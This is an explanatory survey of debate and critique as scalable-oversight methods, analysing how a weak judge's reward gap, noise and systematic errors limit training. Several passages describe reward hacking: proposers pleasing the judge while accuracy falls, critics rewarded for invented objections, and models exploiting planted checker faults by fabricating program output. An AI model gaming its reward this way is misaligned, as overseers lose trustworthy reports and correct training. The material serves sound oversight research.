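# How a weak judge limits what AI debaters and critics can learn

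## What does a debater or critic learn from when a weaker judge gives the reward?

In AI safety, debate is a method for training models on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer alone. Two strong models argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the judge's decision is the reward that trains them. In critique, a closely related method, one model answers and another only comments on the answer. Both methods train models without an answer key. The judge's response is the only feedback, so the models can learn only from differences between its responses.

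The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers already train language models on ratings. A person, or another model standing in for one, scores an output, and training favours outputs that score well. This fails once the rater cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the problem. The 2016 definition is about making good use of limited human oversight. By 2022, the problem was defined as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

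Human oversight is already strained in software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of code will overwhelm human reviewers well before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on debate comes from theory and experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the candidate techniques but cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

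### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks for a model to imitate. A person cannot perform some harder tasks, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can still grade them. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and so on.

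Their game cuts this off at a fixed length. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The two sides followed one line of argument to a point the judge could settle, without the judge needing to think of passports or anyone listing every consideration that bears on the choice.

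The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to test in each setting. If the assumption holds, a debater does best by opening with a true answer. The rules allow this because each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one.

"AI Safety via Debate" models its training on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score. The paper therefore views AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go are the judge. This comparison makes debate look more reliable than it is, because the rules of Go always identify the winner correctly, which a debate's judge may fail to do.

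### One training step

A *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Reinforcement learning* samples responses from the policy, scores each with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward responses more likely. In *self-play*, the opponent is the same model or a copy of it, so the opponent gets stronger as the model does.

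In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class this way on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the ratings.) The same model served as both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training.

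One of their transcripts concerns a problem about three positive numbers x, y and z, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z. The task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F, given that E + F = 8.

The proposer reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. Since F = 8 − E, the product EF equals 16 − (E − 4)², so the task is to find how far E can get from 4. The proposer shows that E is at least (√105 − 3)/2, about 3.62, assumes E can reach that value, and answers (11√105 − 81)/2, or about 15.86. The bound is correct, but no positive numbers attain it. E can fall only to about 3.81, so the real minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97.

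The critic, limited to 100 words, finds the mistake. The three fractions must be the roots of a certain cubic equation, but at the proposer's value of E that equation has only one real root. The judge then reads the question, the solution and the critique, works through the algebra at length, and rules for the critic. It is instructed to decide on the final answer alone, regardless of the reasoning.

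Kenton and colleagues then turn the verdict into a number by sampling the judge eight times. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

A single score gives little information about which words raised it, so the training procedure compares alternatives. It picks one turn at random, keeps everything before that turn fixed, and samples several versions of the turn. For the critic, these are different critiques of the same flawed solution. Suppose one critique identifies the unattainable bound and gets six of the eight votes, while another objects to the notation and gets two. The update then makes critiques like the first more likely. If both get four, the update favors neither, no matter how much better the first is. Likewise, what the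 proposer can learn about being correct depends on the reward gap, which is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers.

The critic never finds out whether its objection was sound. In another transcript from the same experiments, the proposer correctly solves a problem about logarithms, and the critic makes up a complaint about how the solution handles a special case. The judge checks the algebra and rejects the complaint. If the made-up complaint had won the same votes as the valid objection in the earlier transcript, it would have earned the same reward, and training would have strengthened it just as much.

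### Training on debates and holding debates

In the 2018 proposal, the debates happen during training. Afterwards the model can answer without a debate, and the hope is that thousands of rounds against an opponent have made its first answer trustworthy. The word "debate" misleads people here because it suggests staging an argument whenever someone wants an answer. Researchers call that debate at inference, since the models stay fixed. In a separate literature, several models discuss a question and vote to get better answers, with no judge to persuade.

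Much of the experimental work has used fixed models instead of training them, which takes less compute. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran about five million model calls over nine tasks and found that judges did better with debate than with a single advocate assigned a side at random. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed on whether debate was better than letting the judge answer unaided. They stated that these results were not direct evidence about debate as a training method.

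The caution was justified, because training changes the participants. In the 2026 DeepMind runs, the critic's default prompt was to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it was rewarded for rejections regardless of its prompt. An experiment that used the critic without training it would have found it much more agreeable. Work that trains the debaters is newer and scarcer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists stopping debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

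### Who speaks, and what the judge returns

Researchers have tried many formats under overlapping names. Most are variants of these four.

| Protocol | Who speaks | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | The proposer gives an answer and nobody argues about it | Correct or incorrect |
| Consultancy | One model argues for one answer; in some versions the judge asks it questions | Correct or incorrect, or a choice between two answers |
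| Proposer–critic debate | The proposer answers and the critic comments, sometimes with rebuttals | Correct or incorrect |
| Two-sided debate with assigned answers | Two debaters each defend the answer they were given | A choice between the two, or a degree of confidence |

A fifth format is prover–estimator debate. As the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it, a prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true.

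Small differences between setups in the same row can change what the models learn. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat if a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, because half the time it has to argue for something false. In *open* consultancy it picks its own side, which is closer to how a developer would use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the open version for that reason. Its critic may also agree with the proposer, and then both can win or lose together. The DeepMind critic could also agree, but its reward was always one minus the proposer's, so it lost reward if its agreement helped the proposer.

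In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic described how the reward works in the two-sided format. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B gets a small negative one. A graded judgment like this can reflect an argument that shifted the judge's opinion without reversing it, which a single yes or no cannot. If a judge only gives verdicts, averaging eight votes has a similar effect, provided the votes differ.

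### Judge accuracy, proposer accuracy and reward

Studies of debate report several measures of success that are easy to confuse. *Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the truth. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's answer is right, whether or not the judge accepted it. *Reward* is the score the judge gives, plus or minus any adjustment the experimenters make, such as the penalties in the DeepMind runs for overlong critiques and bad formatting. Training uses only the reward. Measuring either accuracy requires an answer key, which is why many experiments use mathematics or code, where researchers have a key and can withhold it from the models.

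A proposer can get better at pleasing the judge while getting worse at its task. When Kenton and colleagues trained one on mathematics without a critic, its reward kept rising even as its accuracy fell, so the run would have looked successful from the reward curve alone.

Judge accuracy can also be misleading. If a proposer is right on 70 problems out of 100 and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is 70% accurate, but the proposer collects full reward every time, including on the 30 wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. The DeepMind team uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and near 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

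The direction of the judge's errors also matters. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. This is a fair account of what the proposer learns, but when the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, a wrongful rejection gives the critic full reward and so teaches the critic something false.

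### What the complexity result promises

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "feasible". This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H alone can settle the problems in the class P. If a model gives H a proof x to check, H can settle the problems in NP, where the answer to question q is yes when some x exists with H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y, which covers still more problems. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial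 amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below 2^64. No feasible judge can check each number, so Alice also states the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false, and Bob says which. They split that half and repeat. After 64 splits one number remains, and the judge, which has only had to add and subtract until then, tests whether it is prime. If Alice's total was true, Bob has no winning reply.

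Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and listed what it leaves out. The theorem assumes that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also concerns optimal play and doesn't cover how a model would learn to play optimally. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play, and they described a way it might not. Both debaters could become honest and, for lack of practice, forget how to expose lies. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

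The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used untrained debaters, so it doesn't show what a debater learns from a weaker judge's reward. An honest player and a liar saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with the pixels they chose and 59.4% of the time with random pixels. The players chose each pixel with a search that ran 10,000 trial playouts and used the judge to score the end of each one.

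Later theory has relaxed the assumption of unlimited debaters. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues constructed games in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies. This shows only that a good strategy exists. UK AISI leaves open whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, could find such a strategy in a realistic training time. One of its worries is that a model may know something through hunches that it cannot easily turn into a step-by-step argument.

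*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that even if the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct, it may not be able to find that strategy. The paper points out that the usual analysis assumes both debaters know the judge, and that debaters who knew exactly how the judge rules could already work out the right answers. In training, they start without that knowledge and have to infer it from verdicts.

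## How does an uninformative judge slow or stop training?

A debater that has to infer the judge's habits from its verdicts can learn only as fast as those verdicts provide information. If the judge makes mistakes, three probabilities are enough to make a first estimate of how much information each verdict provides.

### The reward gap and the noise around it

When the proposer generates many answers to one question, a share p of them are correct. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b. Each answer's reward is the fraction of n votes in its favour, so correct answers receive an average reward of a and incorrect ones receive b. The reward gap is a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index.

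The average reward over all the answers is pa + (1 − p)b. A correct answer earns (1 − p)(a − b) more than this, and an incorrect one earns p(a − b) less. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring the two distances and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives the useful variance, the part of the spread that comes from some answers being right and others wrong:

p(1 − p)(a − b)²

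The rest of the variance in the reward is noise. A yes-or-no vote that comes out "yes" with probability a has variance a(1 − a), so the average variance over correct and incorrect answers is pa(1 − a) + (1 − p)b(1 − b). Averaging n independent votes divides this noise variance by n. The correlation between reward and correctness is then the square root of the useful variance divided by the total variance. The correlations below are for eight votes.

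| Correct accepted (a) | Incorrect accepted (b) | Share correct (p) | Useful variance | Noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0263 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0311 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.0144 | 0.0263 | 0.60 |

The 55/50 judge does favour correct answers, but it would need about 600 votes per answer to match the 70/30 judge with eight. Halving the gap between a judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers roughly quadruples the votes required, because the gap is squared in the calculation. Leniency alone does no harm, because training compares answers with each other, so a bonus given to every answer cancels out. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones has the same gap as one that accepts 50% and 10%.

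In the last row, the judge is unchanged but the proposer has improved. The useful variance is highest when half the answers are correct and zero when all or none are, so the signal shrinks as the policy improves beyond the halfway point. We should therefore expect some slowing late in training even if no model has fooled the judge.

Real judges may also get worse as the answers get better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that score answers during training. In one study, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if it had accepted every correct answer, its reward gap between correct and wrong answers would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. The study tested fixed models, so it doesn't show how fast the gap shrinks during training.

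The result also depends heavily on the votes being independent. A judge that misreads an answer once may misread it the same way eight times. If votes on the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, eight of them provide less information than two independent ones, and the 70/30 judge's correlation with correctness drops from 0.78 to 0.50. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine frontier models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Eight samples from a single model, as in the DeepMind training run, could easily be more correlated.

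### Constant, random and systematically wrong judges

A constant judge accepts every answer or rejects every answer, so all rewards are equal. The gradient is zero because there are no differences in reward to learn from, and sampling more answers doesn't change this.

A random judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. As long as the judge is more likely to approve a right answer (probability a) than a wrong one (probability b), the errors average out over enough votes or enough answers, and the model learns slowly. In the limiting case, the judge flips a coin, so a and b are both 0.5. Rewards still differ from answer to answer, but right and wrong answers have the same expected reward, so more averaging can't help the model tell them apart.

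A systematically wrong judge makes errors that depend on some feature of the question or answer. Suppose it always judges that 0.999… is less than 1. A proposer that correctly says the two are equal loses all eight votes. On that question b exceeds a, so training pushes the proposer towards the error, and extra votes only make the push steadier. The judge's average gap can hide this, because a judge with a gap of 0.8 on most questions and −0.5 on a few still has a high average.

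### Why noise can look like a full-sized signal

Many current training methods use *group-relative advantages*. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

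The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's leniency and the question's difficulty. The division is riskier with a weak judge, because it gives every group's rewards about the same spread, whatever caused the differences.

Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one happens to get five votes out of eight while the others get four. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2026 paper on training recommender systems, calculates that in a group like this, the answer with five votes gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each. They would have received the same advantages if the judge had unanimously accepted that answer and unanimously rejected the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so a one-vote difference has the same effect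 as an eight-vote difference.

Over many groups, the lucky answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so most of the updates cancel. The part that remains is the reward gap divided by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for single votes and large groups. When half the answers are correct, the 70/30 judge gives correct answers an advantage that is on average 0.8 higher than that of incorrect ones. For the 55/50 judge the difference is only 0.1, although individual advantages are just as large. The model's weights therefore keep changing at the usual pace, but mostly in directions set by chance. An experimenter who watches only the size of the updates would not notice that the judge has stopped being informative.

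*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division makes the noise in the update grow in inverse proportion to the reward variance, so the questions on which rewards differ least get the noisiest updates. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's writing when a noisy reward model gave closely spaced scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Kenton and colleagues describe their DeepMind training algorithm only as proprietary, so it is unclear how far this problem applies to their debaters.

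When every reward in the group is the same, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Even a perfect judge produces many such groups. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight will contain only correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial zero-reward answers to these groups. Adding more of them gives each real answer a larger advantage, but the paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance. The real answers still all receive the same advantage, so adding artificial ones cannot show which real answer is better.

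### A judge can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly

Imagine a judge that gives every correct answer 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.50, with no noise at all. It ranks every pair correctly. It is also a poor teacher, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

They prove a lower limit on how long a language model needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes it ten times as long. This happens because the gradient shrinks along with the variance. The gradient's rate of change shrinks too, so the model cannot quickly reach a region where the gradient is larger. The proof assumes exact gradients, as if training could average over every possible answer. In the example above, the 55/50 judge's useful variance is 1/64 of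 the 70/30 judge's, so its limit would be four times as long even with unlimited votes.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models to imitate it and built a sixth that ranked answers exactly as it did but gave them scores that were closer together. The sixth model was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on an imitation that ranked only 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imitations worked better than training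 on the true reward itself.

The advantage didn't last, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and could start to fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Higher variance makes the trained model change faster, but the changes are useful only if the reward model is also accurate. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

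These reward models always give the same answer the same score, so all their variance comes from differences between answers. A judge that flips a coin, however, has the largest variance a single yes-or-no vote can have, and the debater learns nothing from it. The useful measure for debate is therefore how much the judge's *average* verdict differs between answers. It also has to be measured on the current debater's answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can suit one starting policy but give nearly equal scores to another's answers, so a judge that easily distinguishes between a beginner's answers may barely distinguish between an expert's.

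### Training with noisy verifiers

Most experiments on bad feedback come from *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where an answer key or a set of software tests replaces the judge. Researchers can start with a nearly perfect checker, corrupt it by a known amount and see how training changes.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and flipped the test results at chosen rates. They ran the training five times per setting, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

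| Reward gap | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match their theory, which predicts that the share of wrong answers shrinks when the gap is positive, drifts when it is zero, and grows until wrong answers take over when it is negative. The theory also predicts that noise with a positive gap slows learning without changing where it ends, which they call "rate, not fate." A gap of 0.5 should require about twice as many steps as a perfect checker. The experiment supports the prediction about direction, but it was too short to test the one about where learning ends, since every noisy run ended below the clean one.

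The two runs with a gap of 0.3 differ because one checker errs on wrong programs and the other on correct ones. About 87% of the programs were wrong at the start, so errors on wrong programs add far more noise. With 13% of programs correct and single votes, the earlier formula gives a correlation between reward and correctness of 0.23 when the checker wrongly accepts programs and 0.52 when it wrongly rejects them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered the model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8.

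When the checker's errors are random, rejecting correct answers should become more harmful than accepting wrong ones once most answers are correct, because wrongful rejections then supply most of the noise. This matches Rad and colleagues' equations, in which the error remaining after t training steps eventually falls as 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

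Some models learn despite a surprising amount of noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) help explain this tolerance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though both differences were smaller than the uncertainty. A full reversal turns every advantage in the group into its negative. If that happens 20% of the time, the update on average still points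 in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Flipping individual answers does more harm because it scrambles the ranking within the group. The best score was 0.900 with no noise, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped, and 0.864 with 10% of individual answers flipped.

They also replaced the tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass, which is much closer to how a debate judge works. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the size of the policy, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. The researchers ran each judge only once, but the smaller judge did far more damage than moderate random flipping had.

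### When tolerance to noise is misleading

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some of the evidence that training tolerates wrong answers came from bad data. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from an answer key that was 100% wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the correct answer was written differently. After they removed these, a model trained on the wrong key was about 9 points less accurate than one trained on the correct key. With half the key wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

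Their wrong answers were real mistakes by a language model, and each question kept the same wrong answer throughout training. This resembles a judge that works through a problem itself, makes a plausible mistake and then marks the proposer against its own answer. Lv and Plesner's random flips are a poor model of that judge. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute by treating random flips and plausible wrong answers as different kinds of noise.

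They similarly address *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which proves that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy and so seems to contradict "rate, not fate". Its experiments used a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations also predict that training settles at a balance point that depends on the gap. A weaker judge then lowers final performance as well as slowing training, and training longer may not make up the difference.

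Training can still raise accuracy when there is no reward gap. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list three possible explanations. The training algorithm's limit on the size of each update may have amplified reasoning habits the model already had, the model may have seen the test before, or strong models may gain in this way generally. Whichever is right, a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned from the judge. A debate experiment on Qwen models therefore needs a random-reward run for comparison. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

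### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave two small models long sums with decimals and planted specific faults in an otherwise perfect checker. With clean rewards, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to about 90%. Moderate random noise delayed this rise but had little effect on final accuracy.

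One planted fault made the checker accept any answer close enough to the true sum, and the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost everything earned full reward and accuracy stopped improving. Although the fault was systematic, it effectively turned the checker into a constant judge. The gap in reward between right and wrong answers depends on both the judge and the policy, and a policy can close it by learning to give wrong answers that the judge can't distinguish from right ones.

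Another fault was accepting any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model began its solutions with it and otherwise did mostly sound arithmetic. Its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", the same model learned to write a program and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the triggering behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

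The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum wrongly accepted fewer answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse results, apparently because it pushed the models towards consistently over- or underestimating. Models recovered much more easily from wrongful rejections than from wrongful acceptances. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

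These faults were artificial, and naturally occurring ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real software tests that let some faulty programs through. Training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed in any of the three model families, but in one run close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The survey evidence on model judges is less reassuring. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a balanced set of answers, 81% accuracy means a reward gap of about 0.62, which should have been more than enough to train on if the errors had been random.

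### What the critic can learn from a verdict

For a critic, the solution is fixed and only the critique varies. Suppose the solution is wrong and a share s of the sampled critiques identify the real flaw. The judge rejects the solution with probability c after one of these critiques and d after any other. The critic's reward gap is c − d, and its useful variance is s(1 − s)(c − d)².

The critic's gap can be zero even when the proposer's is large. A judge that solves every problem itself and ignores the critique might accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. This gives the proposer a strong training signal. But the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions whatever the critic writes about them, so the critic learns nothing.

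A judge that critiques influence only slightly may not be much better. For example, it might reject a wrong solution 60% of the time after a sound critique, meaning one that finds the flaw, and 50% of the time after an unsound one. If half the critiques are sound and the critic's reward is the average of eight independent votes, the correlation between the reward and the critique's soundness is 0.27. The correlation falls to 0.12 if only one critique in twenty is sound. If none are, training has no sound critiques to reinforce.

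When a solution is correct, no sound objection exists, so if the critic is rewarded for rejections, any difference between the judge's verdicts favours the more misleading critique. The ideal judge for a critic therefore responds to critiques only when the solution is wrong. The critic's training also suffers as the proposer improves. When the proposer goes from 50% to 90% correct, the share of solutions with a real error falls from a half to a tenth, and the critic spends most of its training on cases where only a false objection can earn the reward.

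Kenton and colleagues found that their critic was slow to learn how to convince a frozen judge of the truth, and they suggest that the judge was stubborn or its feedback noisy. These problems need different remedies. Collecting more votes is useless if the judge is stubborn, because its votes stay the same whatever the critic writes. If the votes vary but don't track the quality of the critique, more of them may reveal a small difference between better and worse critiques, provided there is one.

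## Can debaters learn what an unknown judge will accept?

The calculations above assumed that the judge's acceptance rates were known. Debaters in training have to use the same verdicts to learn both which arguments the judge accepts and which answers are right.

Lechner and colleagues turn this into a learning problem that they can analyse exactly. They suspect that earlier theory, including the 2018 complexity result, wrongly treated a strong model's advantage as greater computing power. A widely held thesis in computer science holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If that is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest search problems. When a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to do so, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature.

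### Verifiers, certificates and hidden mistakes

Questions arrive one at a time. In each round, the proposer answers 0 or 1. The proposer and a responder, which acts as the critic, then take turns sending messages called *certificates*. A certificate could be an argument, a quotation or a step in a proof, and the debaters choose each one from a finite list. The judge is a *verifier*, a fixed rule that takes the question and the certificates and returns 0 or 1. The proposer wins the round if this verdict matches its answer.

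A verifier is valid if, on every question, the proposer can force exactly one of the two verdicts whatever the responder sends. That verdict is defined as the true answer, so the true answer is the only one with a defence that no reply can overturn. The debaters know the class their verifier comes from, but not which verifier it is.

After each round, the debaters see only the verdict. A *mistake* is a round in which the proposer's answer differs from the true one, and the debaters never find out which rounds were mistakes. The proposer can win with a wrong answer because the responder missed the refutation, or lose with a right answer because it chose a weak certificate.

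Two earlier papers also treat debate as a repeated game, but they take the payoffs as given. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each debater an oracle, a procedure that returns the best argument against everything the opponent has said so far. The paper measures *regret*, the reward a debater missed by not using the single best argument throughout. With N possible arguments and T rounds, total regret grows no faster than √(T ln N), provided the oracle adds random noise before choosing. For 100-word arguments from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, ln N is only about 1,080, so the average regret per round falls below 0.1 after roughly 108,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

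Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, consider games in which a small unknown set of r arguments always scores higher than the rest, much as grammatical and relevant sentences do in a debate. They bound a stricter kind of regret, which compares a debater with one that had replaced every use of a given argument with the same better one. Their bound is of order √(T r³ log r), which no longer depends on the number of useless arguments.

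When both sides of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Lechner and colleagues object that debaters in these analyses never have to learn which arguments the judge rewards, because the oracle already finds them. The analyses also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

### How an agreeable opponent hides a wrong answer

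In Lechner and colleagues' simplest example, every round has the same question. The proposer chooses an answer, 0 or 1, and a certificate, A or B. The responder then replies 0 or 1. One certificate is sound, which means that if the proposer chooses it, the verdict is the true answer whatever the responder replies. If the proposer chooses the other, the verdict is the responder's reply. The debaters know all this, but they don't know the true answer or which certificate is sound, so they could be facing any of four judges.

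Suppose the true answer is 1 and the sound certificate is A. The table shows what happens if the responder plays along (repeats the proposer's answer) or opposes (gives the other answer).

| Proposer's choice | Is the answer right? | Responder plays along | Responder opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, certificate A | Yes | Proposer wins | Proposer wins |
| Answer 1, certificate B | Yes | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |
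| Answer 0, certificate A | No | Proposer loses | Proposer loses |
| Answer 0, certificate B | No | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |

The proposer picks one of the four combinations at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and discards it for good when it loses. This is sensible because the right answer with the sound certificate never loses. No other strategy guarantees fewer expected losses against the worst opponent.

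If the responder cooperates, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with answer 0 and certificate B. The judge repeats the responder's 0 and the proposer wins, so it keeps this combination and gives the wrong answer in every round. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at least T/4. The exact figure is closer to T/3, because the proposer can also start with answer 0 and certificate A, lose once, and then switch to answer 0 and certificate B. On average, the proposer loses only a quarter of a round over the whole run, so its reward curve would look almost perfect.

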